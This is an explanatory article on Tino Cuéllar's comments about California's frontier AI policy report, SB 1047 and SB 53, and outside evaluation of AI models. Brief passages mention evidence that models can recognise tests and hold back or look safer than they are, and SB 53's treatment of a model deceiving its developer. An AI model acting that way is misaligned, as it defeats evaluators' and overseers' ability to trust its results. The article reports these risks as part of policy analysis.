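# Tino Cuéllar's interviews and public talks on the California frontier AI report

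## Who Cuéllar is, how the report came about, and where he spoke about it

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who goes by Tino, is an American legal scholar and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. In 2024 and 2025 he co-led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (the working group) with Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked the three for advice on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are costly to build. They published their advice as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in draft on 18 March 2025 and in final form on 17 June. Under its approach, called "trust but verify", developers manage and disclose risks themselves, and others can check their claims independently.

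Cuéllar has made few recorded comments on the report. In 2025 he gave a press interview, sat on a panel with his co-leads and signed a joint statement with them. Many people worked on the report, and reporters also asked Scott Singer, one of its two lead writers, to explain it. Attributing views on it to Cuéllar himself therefore takes some care.

### A judge and scholar of regulation

Cuéllar was born in Matamoros, Mexico, and moved with his family to Calexico, California, at 14, according to California Compute's *Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar*. He holds a law degree from Yale and a doctorate in political science from Stanford, and he worked in the Clinton, Obama and Biden administrations. Governor Jerry Brown appointed him to the state supreme court, where he served from 2015 to 2021. In October 2021 he became president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an international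 affairs think tank, and he held that post for as long as the working group existed.

He came to AI through the study of government, not engineering. He is a scholar of administrative law, which governs how public agencies make and enforce rules, and his publications include *Government by Algorithm* (2020). On the court he wrote opinions on technology, privacy and the separation of powers. According to a career summary from Anthropic, the AI company that hired him in 2026, he began organizing AI classes at Stanford Law School nearly a decade earlier. The summary also lists his security work, which includes co-directing Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, serving on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board and co-chairing a task force on nuclear proliferation.

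Cuéllar was publicly discussing AI regulation almost a year before the working group existed. On 12 October 2023 he and his Carnegie colleague Hadrien Pouget appeared on the podcast of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. *Tino Cuéllar and Hadrien Pouget on AI Safety* (Rozenshtein, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) covers what history can and cannot teach regulators of AI, and what an international framework might look like. The working group later drew on historical case studies too, so there may be some continuity. But the episode's topics alone don't show what position he took, and Lawfare, not Cuéllar, wrote the published description, which sets AI's upside against an equally large downside.

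### SB 1047 and the veto

The working group grew out of a vetoed bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored in the 2024 session. The bill aimed to prevent catastrophic harms from the largest and most powerful AI systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Its main requirement was that makers of large models, particularly models that cost more than $100 million to train, test them for specific dangers, according to the article *California takes another crack at regulating AI*. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down quickly, which the press called a "kill switch". Both houses passed the bill despite fierce opposition from industry. Critics feared that it would stifle innovation and crush open-source development, and Li was a prominent opponent.

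Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main public complaint was that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) gives this explanation and notes that he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days.

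The veto message contained another objection, which shaped what came next. In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes in its analysis of the follow-up bill, Newsom accepted that California needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, but he would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". In other words, he wanted the state to use evidence to find out where the technology is heading and what risks come with it before legislating.

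On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Li, Cuéllar and Chayes to help the state develop "workable guardrails", centered on a trajectory analysis of frontier models. This assignment is in some tension with his first objection to SB 1047. He had faulted the bill for singling out large systems whatever their use, then asked his experts to study much the same class of systems, though he left the remedy open.

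Each of the three supplied a quotation for the announcement. Li emphasized scientific evidence as the guide to both innovation and risk. Chayes wanted a robust innovation economy and academic research, along with protection from bad actors and grave harms. Cuéllar wrote that the technology could do a great deal of good but also carried real risks. He said it called for "sustained, careful judgment" and that he looked forward to helping California "get the balance right". Only he mentioned judgment, which may reflect his years as a judge. In his two sentences, he did not comment on SB 1047 or the veto, or say where he thought the right balance lay.

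### From the first update to the final report

The co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models set out their timetable on 11 December 2024 in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). They promised a first draft in the first quarter of 2025, then workshops, discussion sessions or written comments, and a final report by summer for the governor and the legislature. The draft would review recent research on frontier models' capabilities and risks.

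At the foot of that update, the co-leads stated that the group's work was their own scholarship and did not represent the positions of their institutions. Cuéllar therefore co-led the group as a scholar, and his role did not commit Carnegie to its conclusions. Still, Singer was a visiting scholar at Carnegie, and Ian Klaus of Carnegie also contributed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 names in its recommended citation, with Rishi Bommasani and Singer first and the three co-leads last. Cuéllar's name on the whole document is good evidence that he accepted its general position, but rather weak evidence that he chose any particular sentence.

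The group released its draft on schedule, on 18 March 2025. In *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom invited academics, experts and other stakeholders to comment. CalMatters reported that they had until 8 April. The draft's suggestions included independent evaluation of advanced models and possible protections for whistleblowers. It took no position on any bill then before the legislature. Some readers welcomed this restraint, while others thought it left lawmakers with too little guidance.

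On 17 June the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced the final report, which incorporated public feedback. According to a CalMatters story that Pasadena Now carried, the new version also covered how AI had changed in the three months since the draft, including models' greater ability to act independently and to help people make dangerous weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The final report again endorsed no specific bill. The bill that followed from it most directly is SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls a "pared-down successor" to SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto.

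### Where he spoke about the report

Only a few public statements by Cuéllar on the working group and its report are known. The list also includes one later event on AI governance, because it took place within four months of the final report and a recording exists.

Cuéllar's only remarks about the report on the public record from 2025 are a single quotation in TIME magazine, from an interview that June. The same article quotes Singer at greater length. CalMatters also interviewed Singer, rather than Cuéllar, about the final report. In March it had named Cuéllar as an author of the draft but had not quoted him.

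On 15 July 2025, Cuéllar, Li and Chayes discussed the findings at the headquarters of the Bay Area Council, a regional group that campaigns for the growth of the local AI industry. Jason Elliott, a former adviser to Newsom, moderated. No recording or transcript is known, and the Bay Area Council's *Council Hosts Release of Landmark AI Report* quotes none of the speakers. It describes the report as eight principles that favor a "flexible, thoughtful, transparent and evidence-based approach". That phrase is the Council's summary rather than a quotation from Cuéllar, and the Council says in the same piece that it lobbies for this kind of flexibility.

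On the day Newsom signed SB 53, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) published a joint statement by all three co-leads. Readers cannot tell from it which co-lead contributed which idea.

Ten days later, on 9 October 2025, Cuéllar appeared in Palo Alto with Mitchell Baker, co-founder of the software organization Mozilla, at a forum of the research institute SRI. Rachael Myrow of the public broadcaster KQED moderated. Bay Area Science's advance notice, *The Future of Trust* (2025), advertised a discussion of the policy frameworks needed for "democratic, trustworthy AI", which is close to the report's subject. Neither the notice nor SRI's *The future of trust*, which quotes only Baker, mentions the report. SRI's podcast feed has 57 minutes of audio. Without a transcript, the event is a sign of what he was talking about that autumn, but it can't support any claim about his view of the report.

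| Date | Host or publisher | Format | Whose words | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Office of Governor Gavin Newsom | Written statement on joining the effort | Cuéllar's own | Full text |
| 11 December 2024 | Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models | Written update on plans | The three co-leads' | Full text |
| June 2025 | TIME | Press interview | Cuéllar's own | One quotation; no known transcript |
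| 15 July 2025 | Bay Area Council | Panel with Li and Chayes | Cuéllar's own | No known recording or transcript |
| 29 September 2025 | Office of Governor Gavin Newsom | Written statement on SB 53 | The three co-leads' | Published text |
| 9 October 2025 | SRI | Conversation with Mitchell Baker on AI governance | Cuéllar's own | 57-minute audio; no known transcript |

### His later posts at Anthropic

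Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the California companies that the report's recommendations concern. Cuéllar has taken two posts connected with Anthropic, both after the last statement in the table.

The first was a seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that selects members of Anthropic's board and advises the company on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment on 21 January 2026, just under four months after the joint statement on SB 53. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose new trustees in consultation with the company. On joining, Cuéllar credited Anthropic's leadership with "a genuine commitment to thinking deeply about the societal implications of their work". At the time, he planned to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford.

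The second post is inside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy, international engagement and government relations, and he gave up his seat on the Trust to take the job. By the end of September, Pho (2026) had described him as the company's "global face" in *Who is Tino Cuéllar*, a profile for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

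Cuéllar had himself commented on people in this position in April 2026, when he was a trustee but not yet an executive. In an interview for Carnegie India's podcast about the four global AI summits, all of which he had attended, the interviewer asked which group there was hardest to get a straight answer from. He named former government officials who now work for private companies. He said they are often thoughtful but are trying to work out the overlap between "what the company needs them to get across", what interests them personally and what they think the world should know. The exchange is in Singh and Cuéllar (2026), *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, whose transcript is machine-made and may contain errors.

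By his own test, what he says about AI regulation from August 2026 onward calls for some caution, and his remarks as a trustee call for a little. But he made his 2025 statements as president of a think tank and co-leader of a state advisory group, when he held neither Anthropic post. Neither announcement gives the date when the Trust or the company first approached him.

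## What "trust but verify" means, and how the checking would work

In his one quotation in TIME, Cuéllar said the goal of the approach was to "reap the benefits of innovation" without setting "artificial barriers", while thinking along the way about "what we're learning about how it is that the technology is behaving". The remark follows a passage on whistleblowers and incident reports, so he was probably talking about measures that let outsiders see more of what AI companies and their models do. He didn't say what makes a barrier artificial, or what a state should do if it learns something alarming.

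That quotation does not include the phrase "trust but verify," which Singer used in the same article. TIME paraphrased him as tracing it to Cold War arms control treaties. Singer said the approach acknowledges the "substantial expertise inside industry" but also stresses independent checks on safety claims. Cuéllar put his name to the phrase only jointly, in the report and in the co-leads' statement on SB 53. That statement, which Governor Gavin Newsom's office published, credits the law with moving California "towards the transparency and 'trust but verify' policy principles" of the report. Cuéllar is not known to have made the comparison with arms control himself.

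Cuéllar emphasized learning, while Singer emphasized checking what companies claim. The focus on learning responds to what Bommasani and colleagues, borrowing from an international scientific report on AI safety, call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless rules, but if it waits, it may be too late to act. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence. But a scheme that is good for learning isn't necessarily good for checking, because people report mistakes more freely when nobody will punish them, whereas a compliance check has to be able to catch violations.

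### How far the arms control comparison goes

Ronald Reagan made "trust but verify" famous in English by repeating the Russian proverb to Mikhail Gorbachev. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited declared bases, counted missiles and launchers, and watched them being destroyed. Each side could also photograph the other's territory by satellite without asking permission. The treaty banned the whole class of weapon, so even one hidden missile would have been a violation.

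An AI evaluator has less to count than a missile inspector. The closest equivalent to a missile count is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, and Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders might have to monitor a developer's computers to confirm it. Outsiders may have no way to observe the size of the training data. But evaluators mostly want to know what a model can do, and they find out by giving it tasks. If the model completes a task, it has that ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way. The final report also cites new evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested, so they might look safer under evaluation than they turn out to be in use.

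Evaluators have one advantage over inspectors. Thousands of people can examine most prominent models, because companies sell access to them or publish their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Evaluators lose that advantage when a company has not released a model or uses it only internally, and the report argues that oversight should cover those models too. The comparison works as a statement of principle, but it makes the checking sound easier than it is.

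### A case of private knowledge

The report draws its own parallels from American industry, and it ties the energy case most directly to outside verification. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 the Institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels. Bommasani and colleagues recount that six months earlier, an engineer had warned the Institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". They argue that third-party assessment could have given policymakers the evidence to act sooner, but say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

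The case is a strong argument for making companies disclose internal research, and a weaker one for outside testing. By the report's own account, the companies' findings matched independent academic projections, so outsiders already had much of the science. But the public didn't know that the companies privately agreed with it. Outside testing may matter more for frontier models, because developers know the most about their models and outsiders can't study an unreleased one without the developer's help.

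### What developers would disclose

Three of the report's eight principles are general: balance benefits against risks, use many kinds of evidence, and act early, because early design choices are hard to undo. The other five lead to specific mechanisms. None of Cuéllar's known remarks from 2025 discusses these mechanisms individually, so this account of them relies on the report, which he co-wrote.

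Developers would publish where their training data came from, how they assess and reduce risks, how they protect model weights from theft, what tests they and outsiders ran before release, and how people use the model after release. Bommasani and colleagues chose these areas partly because companies disclosed so little about them. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average disclosure scores were 32% for data sources, 47% for risks, 31% for measures against those risks, and 15% for effects after release.

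Most of this would go to the public, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. Sensitive commercial information could go to the government alone, and details of a security flaw would go first to the people who can fix it. Businesses that build on a model could then adjust their safeguards, and regulators could see where rules are needed. The report also expresses hope for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety because everyone can see who is cutting corners.

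Disclosure could conflict with privacy, security, trade secrets, free speech and innovation. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argues that the industry is not yet at the "Pareto frontier", the point where more of one good thing must mean less of another, so companies could reveal more with little or no harm to these other goals. This is plausible, since companies already produce much of the information for internal use. But the report presents the claim as a belief, using the words "strongly believe", and the index doesn't settle it. Its low scores show that companies disclose little, but they don't show how much harm further disclosure would do. Reporting rules also can't make a developer disclose what it doesn't know.

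Whistleblower protection is meant to bring out information that a developer keeps to itself. An employee, or perhaps a contractor, would take a concern to the company's board or a government body, and the law would forbid retaliation. It is difficult to decide which concerns the law should cover. Many existing protections apply to violations of the law, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider also covering good-faith reports of risk. They don't discuss enforcement or non-disclosure agreements, although a worried employee would need to know about both. According to Brookings, SB 53 later required the largest developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

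### Third-party assessment and safe harbor

Developers test their own models and sometimes hire contractors to do it. Bommasani and colleagues want a third group of testers, with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. This group would be larger and more varied than any in-house team and would have less reason to be lenient with the company.

Outside researchers need access to the model and permission to test it. For models already on the market, permission is the bigger problem. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban or even legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, and the report endorses the idea, comparing it to the protection that outside cybersecurity testers have. Researchers would report flaws to the developer and to others affected,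 because a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, often works on several companies' models.

A safe harbor does little to help someone who wants to test a model before its release. For pre-release testing, the report calls for clarity about how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could publish. The report sets no minimum for any of these, so a developer that gave testers two days and disclosed this would still meet the recommendation.

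### Reports of harm after release

Adverse event reporting is the proposed check closest to Cuéllar's remark about learning as we go. Aviation and vaccine safety already have such systems. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues suggest requiring developers to report certain incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. Reports would go to agencies with expertise in the relevant field, which could warn others or use their existing powers. Bommasani and colleagues also advise starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because too many minor complaints could hide serious ones.

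The California Report on Frontier AI Policy acknowledges problems with reporting requirements. Studies of vaccine reactions suggest that people underreport even when the law requires a report. Somebody also has to read the reports, and the federal scheme for cyber incidents is estimated to cost billions of dollars to run over ten years.

One of their suggestions seems to undercut the system. They propose that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it did enough testing before release and published a summary. They say this testing should be verifiable, and the exemption would give companies a reason to do it. But incident reports are valuable mainly because they can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, so good test results are no reason to stop collecting them.

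### Which developers the rules would cover

A threshold is a set value on some measure, and whoever exceeds it takes on heavier duties. The measure could describe the company (its headcount), the resources used to train the model (compute), the model itself (its score on a dangerous task) or the model's impact (its number of users).

Bommasani and colleagues advise against basing thresholds on company size, because small firms such as DeepSeek can build very influential models. Compute has a practical advantage because developers can estimate it before training starts and prepare to comply. The European Union's AI Act uses a default threshold of 10^25 operations, and President Biden's since-rescinded executive order used 10^26. But compute is a poor guide to risk, and Bommasani and colleagues would use it, if at all, as a first filter. They find measures of risk and impact more promising,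 although nobody can evaluate a model before it exists or count its users before release.

Someone also has to check whether the rules apply to a given company. The California frontier AI report cites an earlier AI rule in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether it applied to them. The report warns that if developers can do the same, many may conclude that the rules don't apply to them.

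### One claim, from start to finish

A developer might announce that its new model gives no serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI made a similar claim in a document published with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. It said an internal advisory group had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. In the same document, in a passage that Bommasani and colleagues quote, OpenAI warned that several biology tests suggested its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

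The state would first need to know whether the rules cover the developer. With a compute threshold, the state could tell before training began. A threshold based on scores on biology tests would suit the purpose better, but if the developer ran the test itself, its own result would determine whether anyone else had a right to examine the claim.

The developer defines what "serious help" means. Disclosure would make that definition public, and any expert could challenge it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend asking about marginal risk, meaning the help a model gives beyond what a person could already get from, say, a search engine.

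The checking would be most reliable for test scores, because outside biologists with access and a safe harbor could repeat the developer's tests or write harder ones. It would be harder to judge from those scores how much a model would really help someone, because no common standard exists for measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities. The report notes that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, yet OpenAI placed the model below its threshold. Both results could be right, since answering questions about viruses is different from growing one. The outside biologists would have to make the same kind of judgment as the company, probably with less information.

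Other parts of the claim rest on trust. Outsiders would have to believe that the company tested the version it released and didn't leave out a worse result. Whistleblower protection helps with both if an employee knows about the problem and is willing to speak. Outsiders would also have to believe that the model didn't recognize the test and hold back. Whistleblower protection may not help with that, because employees may not know either.

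After release, incident reports could prove the claim wrong, but a would-be attacker won't file one. The developer might notice suspicious requests if it runs the model on its own servers, but it may see nothing if it has published the weights. An actual attack would disprove the claim too late, so the reports that matter are reports of near misses.

If the checks show that the claim is false, the report leaves the response to existing agencies, future laws, the market and the courts. It proposes no power to stop a release, and Singer told TIME that it "steers clear" of the shutdown requirement in SB 1047.

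### What METR could see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has several times had limited access to models it was testing. It tested o3 before release, over three weeks according to The Decoder, and later complained that it had done the work "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting that more effort would have produced higher scores. Its results therefore showed the minimum o3 could do, but a claim that a model is safe depends on the maximum. METR added that testing before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", and the California report calls for incident reports for the same reason.

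More than a year later, testing before release could still be short. METR had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, though it could read the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). It ran a few tests but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

METR's latest work at Anthropic, now Cuéllar's employer, went much deeper. In October the company announced "employee-like access" for a METR team studying how much AI speeds up the company's own AI research. The reason, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), was that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the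 team worked there for over eleven weeks, interviewed staff about fifteen times and took no payment. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The access let METR check a public claim against private evidence. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic was less sure and considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR read both versions and publicly disagreed with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk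 from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR was doing a real check, since this was its second disagreement with Anthropic in six months. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Outsiders can't repeat the check, though. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, and arguably concerns safety as well as commercial interests. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, which is the kind of openness about restrictions that the California report asks for. Readers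 still have to trust METR where they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't offer a second opinion on evidence they haven't seen.

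## Why a state should act, and how that fits with federal policy

METR got access to Anthropic because the company invited it. Getting access to an unwilling company takes a law, and in June 2025 nobody knew whether California would keep the power to pass one. Congress was working on President Trump's spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters of the moratorium pointed to the cost of complying with a patchwork of laws, since a company that sells the same model in fifty states might have to follow fifty sets of rules. That is a good argument for a single national rule, but the moratorium would have removed the states' rules without putting a national one in their place.

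The final report came out during this fight. The Governor of California announced it in a press release, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), which attacked the moratorium and listed laws it threatened, including bans on AI-generated child pornography and on robocall scams against the elderly. The report does not address the moratorium directly. It comes closest in a remark that some comments on the draft arrived before "recent developments at the federal level". Bommasani and colleagues do, however, list a fuller discussion of how state policy relates to federal policy among their changes since March. Newsom's office was using the report for its own case against the moratorium, so the tone of the press release is no guide to Cuéllar's views.

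Cuéllar has made no known statement of his own on the moratorium or on preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law), at the July 2025 panel or elsewhere. The case for state action is therefore one he signed with others.

### The case for a state law

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he left open the possibility of a state law, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act (quoted in Tech Policy Press). The report's reasons for state action include the presence of many leading AI companies in California and a state's basic duty to keep its citizens safe. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that the chance to shape a technology early may not last, and they use the history of the internet to show what happens when legislators miss it.

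In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread to 5% to 10% of the machines on the internet within a day. Researchers had known for years about the kinds of weaknesses it exploited, but no rules required anyone to fix them. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that when legislators don't act, oversight falls largely to the courts, which work case by case and after the damage is done.

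The tobacco example is more relevant to preemption. From 1966, cigarette packs in the United States had to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones that a bill in South Dakota would have required. Weaker federal rules then preempted the states' efforts. The moratorium would have gone further, since it offered no federal rule. Preemption can do great harm when the states are right, as it did with tobacco, but one example can't establish how often they are right, and a state can also write a bad law that Congress would be right to override.

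### Would a California law reduce the patchwork?

The report accepts that inconsistent rules are costly, but says carefully targeted California rules could reduce the burden on developers by helping to align standards and giving other states a "blueprint". In a passage that Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* highlights, it adds that state policy should leave room for federal action that offers consumers "a comparable degree of protection" to state law.

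A California law could save money if other states were going to legislate anyway, because a shared template could spare developers a lot of duplicated work. If those states would otherwise have done nothing, the California law is one more law, and a popular template might tempt them to pass their own. In 2025 it was more realistic to assume that other states would legislate. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills the year before, and New York and Illinois were considering frontier bills of their own.

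Other states would also have to copy the model closely. If one state requires accidents to be reported within three days and another within fifteen, a company can satisfy both by always reporting within three. But if the two states define an accident differently, the company needs two procedures and lawyers to determine which applies. Following the shorter deadline everywhere also has a political drawback, because the strictest state sets the rule for people who did not elect its legislators.

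A frontier law also leaves most of the patchwork of state AI laws in place. The state laws that Bommasani and colleagues cite include a Utah law that makes chatbots identify themselves and a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people. Even if every state copied California's frontier law word for word, a business that uses AI to screen job applicants would face as many different rules as before. The report's argument works best for disclosure by a handful of very large developers, since a company can publish one safety document and use it everywhere.

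### What SB 53 requires

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the spending bill. The debate over preemption continued, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which Cuéllar then led, noted that the debate had moved to the center of practical policymaking. Meanwhile, California was free to legislate. On 9 July State Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill, SB 53, into a transparency measure based on the report, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

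SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also follow the framework and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which analyzed the bill shortly before it passed, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

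| What the report proposed | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and test results | Requires this of large developers |
| Publish the sources of training data | Does not require it |
| Third-party assessment | Does not require it; large developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| Safe harbor for outside researchers | Does not provide one |
| Whistleblower protection, perhaps for contractors too | Protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, but not contractors |
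| Adverse event reporting | Requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; lets the public report too |

SB 53's biggest omission is a requirement for outside checks. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, along with the protection for contractors, to meet opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. A large developer that gives no outsider access to its model can comply with SB 53 by disclosing that fact.

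The incident rules are narrow. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Near misses, which are the most useful incidents to report, usually don't count. One exception is when a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have the heavier duties. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* also states that the bill creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

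SB 53 only partly follows the report's advice on thresholds when it sets which developers it covers. It uses compute as a first filter, but its second test is revenue, a measure of company size. A developer with a dangerous model and little revenue has to publish a basic report on the model but doesn't have to publish a safety framework.

SB 53 does address the patchwork problem. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws or guidance that meet certain conditions, apparently so that an equivalent federal rule could replace the state's. It also bars California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The state had objected to Congress restricting states in roughly the same way, though unlike Congress, it put a rule of its own in place.

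### The joint statement at the signing

In a four-sentence response to the law, Cuéllar, Li and Chayes wrote that it "moves us towards" the principles of their report. They did not name anything the law lacked. The committee had used stronger wording, describing the bill as one that "seeks to implement" the report's recommendations. The weaker wording suits the law, which adopts much of what the report says about trust but rather little of what it says about verification. The three may have chosen that wording deliberately, or it may just reflect the usual modesty of a press statement.

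They went on to predict more breakthroughs and said that AI policy should keep emphasizing scientific review and "keeping America at the forefront of technology". The state law they praised could serve that national goal. The report had argued that safety failures could damage the reputation of American AI abroad, so good state rules might help American companies sell their products. If that is right, it answers the complaint that state laws weaken the country in its competition with China. The statement gives no evidence for this, though, and doesn't mention Congress or preemption.

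The statement appears in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), in which the governor blames the federal government for failing to enact a sensible AI policy and says SB 53 "fills this gap". Cuéllar's entry identifies him as a former justice and a former member of a National Academy of Sciences committee but omits his post at Carnegie. The entries for Li and Chayes include their university positions.

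### Preemption returns, and other states follow

The dispute over state laws resumed within months. On 3 December 2025 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he did not oppose preemption in principle but wanted a reasonable national standard first. State law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", he said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). His position is close to the report's condition of comparable protection. Later that month Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the department has to win in court. Its AI litigation task force is targeting California's laws, among others, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

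By October 2026 New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups them with California's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This is decent evidence for the report's prediction that California could provide a model, but weaker evidence that California caused the other laws, because both states were already considering bills before SB 53 passed. Three laws on the same subjects can still differ in their definitions, and those differences would cause much of the extra cost.

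### The Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53

On 10 November 2026 Carnegie published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Singer was again the lead writer, and Cuéllar was one of twelve others in the writing group. *Trust but Verify* calls the law a "critical first step" and says California should also strengthen the system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and may improve itself very quickly.

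The first two tasks correspond to the gaps in SB 53. The summary describes the law as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, which seems to overstate what a law without audits can do. The state can read what developers send it and the attorney general can sue, but neither can do much about a test the developer never ran.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat California as an experiment whose results could inform Congress. This goes further than the 2025 report, which mostly offered California as a model, because Congress could also learn from an experiment that failed. They also say that many decisions still lie ahead, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

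The author list places Cuéllar at Carnegie, with a note that he completed the work there and is "now at Anthropic". Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as a bill and now has to comply with it. The note omits his earlier seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he may well have held while the group was still writing. Another member of the writing group now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53, and one of the advisers is now at OpenAI.

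In a statement on his appointment at Anthropic, Cuéllar said policymakers were realizing that AI had reached an "inflection point". In the remarks quoted in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026), he also described a choice between extraordinary benefits and "enormous risk and growing inequality", but did not discuss whether states or Congress should act.

### Newsom returns to audits and shutdowns

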